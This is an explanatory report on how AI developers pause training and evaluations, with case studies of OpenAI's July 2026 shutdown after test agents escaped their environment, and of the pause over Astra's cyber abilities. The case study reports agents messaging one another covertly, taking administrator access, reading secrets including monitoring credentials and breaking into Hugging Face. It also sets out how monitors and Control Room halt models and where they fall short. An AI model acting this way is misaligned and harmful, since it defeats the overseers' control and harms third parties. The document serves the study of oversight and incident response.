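# What happens in practice when an AI developer pauses development

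## What has to be stopped, and how a training run is halted

A development pause is a temporary stop, on safety grounds, to some or all of the work that makes an AI model more capable. Several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have published frontier safety policies that link such a pause to the results of their own tests. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. The trigger for a pause may be a model crossing a threshold before its safeguards are ready, a security incident that exposes a weakness, or a government order. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training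 for two weeks* (2026).

What a pause involves depends on what the developer is running when the pause is triggered. The number of separate computing jobs, or workloads, can be very large. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports failure statistics from 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

### What is running on the day of a trigger

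The largest job is usually pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this on about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, in several neighboring data center buildings. A model in pretraining takes no actions, and its predictions are used only to calculate its errors.

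Reinforcement learning (RL) normally comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the model according to how its attempts score. Many of the tasks now require the model to operate a computer, so each attempt needs an environment, such as a simulated desktop or a folder of code. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes one training setup with up to 32,000 environments on roughly 400 machines.

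Evaluations are shorter jobs that test what a model can do. They can be riskier than their size suggests, because a developer may switch off some of a model's safeguards to find the limit of its abilities. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident describes evaluations of this type, in which the models had a command line, a programming language and sometimes a browser. One internal service supplied these tools to both evaluations and training runs.

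Employees also use unreleased models for their own work, above all as coding agents. Finally, there are the deployed models, which customers use through apps, through programming interfaces (APIs) that connect the model to their own software, and through the clouds of partner companies. A stop works differently on each route. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about its then unreleased model Astra, explains that when the company's monitoring system pauses a task, a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, whereas a task run through the API ends. On a partner's cloud, the developer may need the partner's help to stop the model.

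A pause in development can leave a deployed model in service, because the model does not become more capable without further training. Whether it should depends on what triggered the pause. If the deployed model already shows the dangerous behavior, the developer can roll it back, replacing it with an earlier version, or withdraw it, ending access whether or not another model takes its place.

### Checkpoints

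Pretraining proceeds in steps. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, the software measures the error, and a program called the optimizer adjusts the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to reduce it. A step takes about 20 seconds on Meta's cluster. Every few minutes or hours, the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. It contains the weights, the optimizer's working records and the run's position in its training data.

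Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, set out the sizes for a common arrangement. The copy of the weights that does the computing uses 16-bit numbers, or 2 bytes per parameter (a parameter is one learned number). The optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, along with two running averages that help it choose the next adjustment, and these take 12 bytes more. A model with one trillion parameters then needs 14 terabytes:

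| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of past corrections | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

Other checkpoint formats differ somewhat in size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a checkpoint that omits the 16-bit copy of the weights because the software can rebuild it from the 32-bit copy. This checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 1,863 gibibytes (about 2 terabytes) for a model with 166.7 billion parameters. Some systems write two separate files. The RL run in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) saved 923 gigabytes for resuming training and about 225 gigabytes of 16-bit weights for running and testing the model.

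The gap between the two figures matters for security. Running a model to produce outputs (inference) requires only the weights, which take up 2 of the 14 terabytes in the worked example. The other 12 are kept for further training, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that training can become erratic if it resumes without the optimizer's running averages. A developer who kept only the weights would make further training harder, but the model would be just as usable and as easy to steal.

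Ending a training job does not by itself account for every copy of the model, because some training systems store copies in several places to protect the run against hardware failure. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps recent states in a machine's own memory and in that of a neighboring machine, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage. ByteDance's system uses memory and local disks, also with backups on other machines. The remaining questions concern weight custody: who holds copies, where, under what encryption, and who may load them.

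### What an abrupt stop costs

If the system saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an abrupt stop loses at most 30 minutes of work, and 15 on average if it comes at a random moment. Wan and colleagues cite 30 minutes or 100 steps as a typical interval. At Meta's pace of about 20 seconds per step, 100 steps take about 33 minutes.

Engineers can lose even less work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a feature that saves a job's current state before ending it. ByteDance's system can save at every step while slowing training by less than 1 percent.

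On 100,000 GPUs, half an hour of lost work is 50,000 GPU-hours. Leaving the same machines idle for two weeks loses 33.6 million, or 672 times as much. Nearly all the computing time lost in a long pause therefore comes from idle chips, which the developer can often put to other work. The Olmo-core format, for example, lets a run resume on a different arrangement of machines from the one it started on, so a paused run need not keep its hardware reserved.

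Large training runs often stop and restart for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model with 405 billion parameters on about 16,000 GPUs, reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, an average of once every 2.8 hours. Operators or scheduled maintenance caused 47 of the stops, and faulty hardware caused most of the others. The run still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, and only three of the stops required significant manual work.

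More recently, Wan and colleagues recorded 28 separate runs of one ByteDance job in ten days on 1,000 GPUs. Across the company, staff deliberately stopped and restarted jobs 9,582 times in three months, mostly to change the code or try new settings. Changing the code on 16,384 GPUs took 65 seconds from request to resumed training if the job kept the same machines, and 768 seconds if the whole job went back through the queue. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, which would leave as little as 8 minutes in 18, or 44 percent, for training.

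Halting a pretraining run is routine, but a pause on safety grounds differs technically from a repair because the run has to stay stopped, and the surrounding software is built to restart it. ByteDance's controller diagnoses a fault, replaces the suspect machines and restarts the job, usually without human approval. To address the 18-minute problem, Meta divided the run into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that when one group fails the others carry on. Switching off some of the machines would therefore slow such a run without ending it. Ending it requires stopping the whole job through the software that manages it and disabling the automatic restart.

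Meta found that when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop together, a data center's power draw can suddenly change by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid. An orderly shutdown can take this into account, but an emergency shutdown may not be able to.

### Why halting an RL run means halting inference

In an RL run, copies of the model attempt tasks, and a trainer uses the scored attempts to update the weights. *MintAct* (2026) describes this loop for an agent that operates phones, websites and desktops. One component sends out tasks and collects the attempts, a queue holds the attempts until the trainer uses them, and a synchronizer periodically sends new weights back to the copies. The copies are running inference, and without their attempts the trainer has no data to train on.

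In many current systems, the two sides run at the same time on different GPUs. *PEARL* (2026) notes that industrial developers increasingly work this way because neither side then has to wait for the other at every update. In the design described in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the weights may change several times while the model works on a single task. *DORA* (2026) keeps several versions of the model acting at once.

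Stopping the trainer therefore would not fully halt a run. The weights would stop changing, but the copies already acting would keep running code and using tools until something else stopped them. This matters in practice because models do take unwanted actions in training. In May 2026, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later, in another run, an agent used the same server to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file.

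OpenAI's first large stop after the July incident accordingly targeted inference. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused inference by its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. The pause applied whether or not the model was learning at the time.

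RL systems can already stop the acting side of a run, because they routinely interrupt it during training. Before each weight update, the MintAct system stops sending out new tasks and lets the model finish the responses it is generating. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a coordinated abort, sent to every worker, that cancels the attempts in progress and tears down their environments. A developer facing a trigger has to choose between these methods. Letting work finish preserves more of it but gives a misbehaving agent extra time, especially when tasks run for hours. Aborting is faster, but it cannot undo anything the agent has already done outside its environment, such as leaving a file on a shared server.

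Operators also need to abort a run carefully if they plan to resume it. Carelessly written software may score a task that an operator cut short as one that the model failed. *K2-Horizon* warns against scoring infrastructure failures as zero, because the model would then learn from an outcome it did not cause. The same reasoning applies to a safety stop, and the simplest remedy is to discard the interrupted attempts.

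### How wide a pause can be

The narrowest pause stops a single training run, evaluation or internal service. Everything else continues, including other jobs that use the same model. This suits a fault limited to one test or environment.

A pause on a model family stops all training, testing and staff use of a group of related models, and it may extend to products. It suits cases where the reason for pausing is the model itself, such as a dangerous skill or a tendency to evade controls. It is harder to carry out because the developer needs to know which checkpoints exist and which later models descend from them. OpenAI stopped evaluations in July 2026, then shut down a family of research models, and then extended the stop to models derived from the one at issue.

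A company-wide pause stops all work that makes any model more capable. Read strictly, that includes small experiments and improvements to existing products. It need not include inference for safety testing, because a developer that runs no models cannot gather evidence that its new safeguards work. A pause can also cover one type of work on several models. OpenAI's August pause applied to RL on its latest models while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so the phrase "paused training" is vague unless the developer specifies which training.

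### Six questions to ask of any pause

The mechanics above leave a developer with several choices, and the answers to six questions describe most of what happens in a given case.

1. Who decides? For a single workload it may be the engineers on call. OpenAI's rule from August 2026 gives its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is false, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. A wider stop affects more teams and more revenue, which makes it likelier that the decision rests with executives.

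2. What stops? A full answer gives the scope, the types of work, and whether tasks in progress finish or end at once. It also covers inference, for the reasons above.

3. What happens to the weights? The developer can leave them where they are, move them to restricted storage, encrypt them again with new keys, or delete them. Deletion is the only one of these that rules out a restart from the same point, and it works only if the developer finds every copy.

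4. What happens to users? They may notice nothing, lose certain features, find themselves using an older model after a rollback, or lose access altogether.

5. Whom does the developer tell, and when? Candidates include its own staff, any outside party that the model has harmed, customers, cloud partners, regulators and the public.

6. What permits a restart? A restart condition states what the developer must show, and to whom, before the work resumes. It can apply to the pause as a whole or to each workload separately. OpenAI took the second course in 2026 and reviewed its paused research jobs one at a time, so that some were running again while others still awaited changes.

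## An emergency stop: how OpenAI shut down a model family in July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from one research model, which OpenAI never intended to release and only a few of its staff used. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives the date of each step in the shutdown that followed, from July 19 to July 29.

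The dates come from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, spent six days at the company studying what the agents did, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so it ended before the stop began.

### The alert of June 27

OpenAI had a chance to stop three weeks earlier, on June 27, when a security monitoring tool flagged a program that was probing machines in the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They found that the agents taking the test were using an internal server to leave one another messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face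 breach* lists this among several warnings that the company failed to act on.

The monitoring tool had worked, and the responders had understood much of what it found. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons for letting the run continue. Signs of hacking may have looked less alarming because the test measured hacking. In late May, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the next alert did not know that the board existed.

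That alert came on July 5, after heavy use by the agents caused a server outage. Responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorized. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt the server with the known flaws fixed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again, and three days later they had access to Hugging Face's systems.

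The interruption of July 5 to 7 was in effect a short pause with a weak condition for restarting. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about but had not established whether the models would look for others. Stopping the run on June 27 might therefore not have prevented the break-in if the test had resumed a few days later on the same terms, but it would have ended that run before June 29, when agents first ran their own code on the server.

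The two accounts OpenAI published on August 26 differ slightly on whether it should have responded sooner. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have.

### From one test to a model family

The alert that led to the stop came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when the monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the same server. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, taken control of a machine underneath their test environment and created a new administrator account. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool.

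| July 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19th, 17:37 UTC | Began ending active ExploitGym runs and disabling the test |
| 20th | Blocked all new launches of ExploitGym |
| By the 23rd | Workloads of the research model's family reported shut down; weights locked |
| 25th | All training and inference on the main model and on models derived from it |
| 29th | A further checkpoint from the same family, newly discovered |

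OpenAI had to prevent new runs as well as end the active ones, because a researcher or an automated schedule could have launched the test again. OpenAI changed ExploitGym so that any attempt to start it would fail, and removed it from the index of available evaluations. In the first hours of July 20, responders also shut down six groups of containers that the models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts.

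The broadest measure applied to every model that used the affected infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down the container service that supplied tools to training runs, and later restored it with restrictions. At first, no workload on the service could make outbound connections. In the days immediately after the discovery, OpenAI also paused tool-using inference in the research clusters, as described in the previous section.

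OpenAI also learned on July 20 how serious the matter was. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while dealing with a break-in. OpenAI had been investigating misbehavior in one of its tests, and now knew that the model had attacked another company. It disclosed the attack publicly on July 21.

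The entries for July 23 and July 25 are hard to reconcile. If all the family's workloads had shut down by the 23rd, no training or inference on the main model should have been left to stop on the 25th. The technical report does not explain the overlap. Most likely, the first entry records what teams had reported about the jobs they knew of, and the second records a general order that also covered derivative models. Either way, the family was not fully shut down on the 23rd, because responders found another checkpoint on the 29th.

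On July 28, the day before that discovery, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement on the incident to say that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. That may have been accurate for that model, but it was not yet true of the whole family.

Two models outside the family had also misbehaved. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and an unreleased relative of OpenAI's next model, Astra, regained administrator access to the internal server on July 19. OpenAI reports no comparable shutdown of either. Sol stayed in service, and customers lost no features. OpenAI argues that Sol could stay in service because the test had run without the safeguards that surround its products. The company later found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure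 during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. For research use of both models, it relied on the wider restrictions on tools and networks.

### Why the stop took ten days

Ending a training job takes seconds or minutes, so that step cannot explain why the stop lasted ten days. OpenAI has not given a reason, but its documents suggest several.

The list of workloads to shut down grew as responders answered each new question about the attack. The July 19 alert concerned credentials, and they connected it to ExploitGym only after some investigation. They then had to work out which models had taken the test, which of those had driven the attack, and which other models descended from the main one.

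OpenAI also had no central way to find those workloads. Five weeks later, it was still developing tools to identify and halt evaluations by type across its research systems. Without such tools, responders have to work from the records of individual teams and services, and the same checkpoint may appear in a training run, an evaluation and an internal coding service.

OpenAI describes the checkpoint found on July 29 as "low-traffic", meaning that it received few requests. Responders who search for activity find busy jobs first and can miss a model that is idle at the time. To be sure of finding everything, they need an inventory of stored checkpoints that records which model each one came from.

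They were also repairing a compromised network while they searched. Agents had gained the ability to issue themselves new administrator credentials, so deleting the accounts they had already made was not enough. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the affected machines and began rebuilding a computing cluster, a database and the storage behind them. Some of this had to go slowly because investigators needed the agents' files as evidence before anyone removed them. Engineers were already clearing some paused workloads to restart before the shutdown was complete.

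How much the delay mattered depends on what the remaining workloads could do. OpenAI cut the container service's outbound connections within about a day of the first stop, which removed the most obvious danger. It spent much of the time after that finding and accounting for the rest of the model family. OpenAI has not disclosed what the last checkpoint was doing before July 29, or whether it had access to tools.

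### What happened to the weights

Shutting down every workload leaves the model's files intact, and anyone with access could load them again. OpenAI therefore made several changes to the custody of the weights, which it collectively calls quarantining them.

OpenAI first isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, so that ordinary research jobs can no longer load them and the company has a single place to guard. Moving the files doesn't affect copies elsewhere, including any already in the memory of a machine running the model, so the company also has to stop the workloads.

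OpenAI then removed the "available copies" from their original locations in its research systems. This guards against accidental use, because a script or restarted job that tries to load the checkpoint from its old location will fail. But a company can remove only the copies it knows about, and it can easily overlook the backups that training systems make. Removal also doesn't affect derivative models, whose weights are separate files that retain much of what the original learned, so OpenAI needed a separate order to stop them.

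The next step was rekeying, or changing the encryption keys so that the old ones no longer open the files. This is a sensible precaution after an intrusion in which agents read hundreds of secrets. However, OpenAI has not reported that any of those secrets protected model weights, and its technical report describes no theft of weights. Rekeying cannot protect a copy that somebody has already decrypted, or an older encrypted copy whose key has leaked.

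The work involved in rekeying depends on the method. Encrypting everything again means rewriting every file, which is slow when a single checkpoint takes up terabytes. Many storage systems avoid this by encrypting the data's key with a second key and changing only the second one. That is much faster, but it does not help if an intruder already has the first key. OpenAI has not specified which method it used, and said in its August 26 report only that it "began" rekeying, a month after the public update that described the model as encrypted.

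Finally, OpenAI restricted access so that researchers who had used the model could no longer load it. This prevents a well-meaning employee from restarting an experiment, but it doesn't remove what people have already made with the model, such as outputs saved as training data for another model. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to change the access rules, and on July 19, agents held such rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters.

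None of these steps destroyed the model. Deleting it would have made it more certain that nobody could run it again, but would also have removed evidence. Investigators may need to run a model to learn why it behaved as it did. By late August, several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios. The company's workload-by-workload reviews could allow models to return, with limits on a job's environment, network access and prompts, and rules on how staff monitor and review it.

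Some of the emergency measures have since become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Astra in September, lists encryption and tighter access controls for that model's checkpoints among the standing safeguards.

### The 30-minute rule and the other changes

In August, OpenAI announced four changes to how it stops work. The first to take effect was the 30-minute rule, under which OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity unless they can conclusively dismiss a highest-priority alert in that time. Monitoring software examines a model's written reasoning and actions. If it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues such an alert and pages the responders at any hour. OpenAI also aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detection, so about an hour may pass between detection and a pause.

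The rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false before continuing, and it was not false. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on how the software or staff classify an event. The June alert came from a network security tool, and a responder might well have rated it below the highest level.

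The rule would have called for a pause by 12:33 UTC on July 19, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But staff would have needed to know what to pause, and they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later.

OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to close this gap by watching individual workloads. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But the people who made this estimate already knew what to look for. The estimate also covers only detection, which was not the problem on June 27. OpenAI says the monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference computing it monitors.

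The second change was a set of tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. With these tools, responders could have stopped every ExploitGym run, or every run using the research model, with one instruction.

Third, OpenAI was working on a system to end an evaluation automatically if the people it paged did not respond "within a short period of time", though it did not say how short. This would cover cases in which nobody is awake or available to apply the 30-minute rule. For severe problems, the company eventually wants a shutdown that needs no human decision.

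Finally, OpenAI promised to define who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outside parties and approve a restart. A new protocol would sort incidents by severity and set a response for each level. For RL runs, separate thresholds would determine whether staff contain a problem at once, correct it during training or leave it until the next run. The August documents do not include the rules themselves or name the people who hold these powers.

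### What OpenAI has delivered

The 30-minute rule was already in use when OpenAI described it on August 18. At that point, OpenAI required the monitoring behind it for all tool use by Astra models, and for training and evaluations that used tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November 18, the monitoring covered every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

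In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system described in *Control Room* that tracks every research workload that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop as one of OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

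凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identifier. A running job must keep requesting the model's next output from an inference engine, which checks each time whether the job still has permission. Once Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the engine rejects its requests. This can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

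If Control Room breaks down or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the engine rejects all requests until it is working again. This matters because agents had obtained credentials for a security tool in an earlier incident, and agents that disabled Control Room would stop their own work. A fault in Control Room can also interrupt legitimate research. In November, this protection covered all research jobs on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company was extending it to others.

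The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so deciding now takes far longer than stopping. By refusing inference, Control Room can prevent an RL run from generating new attempts, but it cannot stop pretraining, which does not depend on inference requests. Cutting off a model's output also does not end programs the model has already started or remove accounts it has created. Even with Control Room, responders would still have had to do most of the cleanup they did on July 20.

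OpenAI has introduced automatic stops in at least some cases. 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring software can pause a job directly when the risk is high enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the safeguards that OpenAI published on November 18, says that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. These stops go beyond the August plan because nobody has to be paged first. They do not replace the promised timer, which would handle alerts that the software sends to a person who does not answer.

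It is less clear whether OpenAI made progress on decision rights. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for operating training runs and investigating misbehavior by models, and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules.

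## A pause set off by a capability threshold: OpenAI's Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of the work on Astra in August because of what tests suggested the model could do, whereas its July shutdown was a response to something its models had already done. Developers wrote their frontier safety policies with cases like Astra's in mind, and OpenAI had published a rule for them in April 2025.

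### The Critical-level clause

The rule appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety policy. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and automating AI research. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and security controls while OpenAI develops it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

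A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and build working attacks of every severity on them without human help. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's policy for such a model is to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard". The policy contains no other instruction for hacking at this level, and its wording for the Critical level in the other two categories is almost the same.

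OpenAI did not define "development". The word could mean only the training that makes this model more capable, or it could also include testing, use by staff and preparation for release. It is also unclear whether the halt extends to other models. Stopping work on one model while continuing with its successor would add little safety, because the successor would probably be at least as dangerous.

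The clause does not mention weights, so OpenAI could leave them where they are or restrict access to them. It also does not mention customers, although OpenAI might find that a model is at the Critical level only after releasing it. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may later reveal more capabilities.

The framework requires a halt until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards. Read literally, this condition would let OpenAI end the halt by writing down the safeguards it intends to build. But other passages require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so a list alone would not be enough to justify continuing.

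OpenAI also never set out the Critical standard in the framework, whose appendix of example safeguards covers only the High level. In 2025, the company had no Critical-level models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

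This procedure is designed for releases. After reviewing a model's safeguards, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose different safeguards or conditions for deployment. The framework has no equivalent steps for halting or restarting a training run. In an emergency, the group can fast-track its review of a risk while its chair and the leadership agree on an immediate response.

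The group must also try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk of severe harm. That instruction favors a partial pause over a full one, which may help explain what OpenAI did in August.

### Two triggers

OpenAI had two reasons to stop work that summer, the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results, and it tends not to distinguish them in its announcements. It stopped tool-using inference early on in response to the break-in. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", before it reviewed workloads one by one.

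The two-week pause in RL was probably a response to the break-in too. It covered training of the company's latest models intended for deployment, including some training for Astra. OpenAI did not give dates, but on August 18 it described the two weeks in the past tense. If they were over by then, the pause began no later than August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to strengthen its infrastructure, which supports this order of events.

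The threshold set off a different pause, on August 7. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had come to this view the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinion. Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls. These controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. The company also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organizations test the model.

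Eleven days later, many workloads were still on hold. Each had to move to an environment that met the new requirements. Any job that ran code written by a model needed stronger isolation, and OpenAI redesigned the network so that compromising one system would not be enough to reach the internet. The strictest requirements applied to Astra, models specialized in hacking, and all other cybersecurity work.

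OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers intend. This order makes sense for a pause that is meant to end, because the developer needs such research to judge whether other work can resume. The research still carries risk, because safety tests may give the same model the same tools. OpenAI required even these workloads to meet the new standard before they restarted.

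The longest hold OpenAI described was on its largest planned RL run. On August 18, the company was holding this run while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved. In September, it said the larger runs it had held back were training for future versions of Astra. The version OpenAI was about to sell did not depend on them.

| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models' inference with code or internet-capable tools, in research clusters | Immediately after the July break-in came to light | One workload at a time |
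| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | After the break-in; probably by August 4 | After two weeks |
| Astra work below the new security standard | August 7 | One workload at a time; many still on hold on August 18 |
| Largest frontier RL run | Date not given; on hold on August 18 | August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Date not given | Still on hold on September 1 |

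During the pause, Astra workloads that already met the new controls kept running, as did smaller training runs and evaluations, and staff prepared the model for release. The only type of training OpenAI mentioned pausing in its August 18 announcement was RL, so pretraining may have continued throughout. OpenAI does not describe any day on which all work on Astra stopped.

### What the pause cost

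OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure. It released Astra 27 days after the August 7 announcement. The company did not disclose when it had originally planned to release the model, so it is hard to tell how much of that time was delay. The cost also depends on whether the chips meant for the paused runs sat idle or did other work.

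Monitoring uses extra compute for as long as it runs. The overhead is about 20 percent of the compute used for the monitored inference alone, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes it as "a fifth of the machine". A job that used 1,000 GPUs to generate a model's outputs would need the equivalent of about 200 more to monitor them. Pretraining would not add to this overhead.

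The monitoring is expensive because detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces, then pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its main RL runs. It was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters, the company had underestimated what that model could do.

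### The Critical designation and the restricted release

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, during which it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

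Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These abilities are serious, but the designation required judgment because the first test for the Critical level refers to "many" systems and "all severity levels", and OpenAI did not put a number on either. It based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole.

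OpenAI released Astra two days later with limits on customers' use of its advanced cyber features. The company restricted them because of concerns about hacking, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that a flaw can be attacked. A small group of testers had access to the advanced features first, and OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a program for defensive security work.

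OpenAI enforces the limits partly by training Astra to refuse forbidden requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Separate software checks for misuse, and OpenAI makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky. The company also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

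The Critical-level clause concerns development, so safeguards for release could not satisfy it. Restricting customers' access does not change what the model can do inside OpenAI, where the July incident began.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A developer can withhold a model from release without pausing any training.

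### The evidence for restarting, and who judged it

To restart, most workloads had to run in an environment that met the new security requirements. OpenAI did not say who checked this.

The condition for restarting the largest RL run was broader. On August 18, OpenAI said it would use smaller runs to assess its models' behavior, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. On September 1, it reported that the run had restarted on August 28, after "the new safety and security requirements were put in place". It did not publish the results of the smaller runs, say what results would have kept the largest run paused, or name the person or group that approved the restart.

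Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would naturally have conducted a review, and leadership would then have made a decision. This may have happened. But the framework commits OpenAI to publishing its findings only for major deployments, so the company did not have to explain a decision to resume training.

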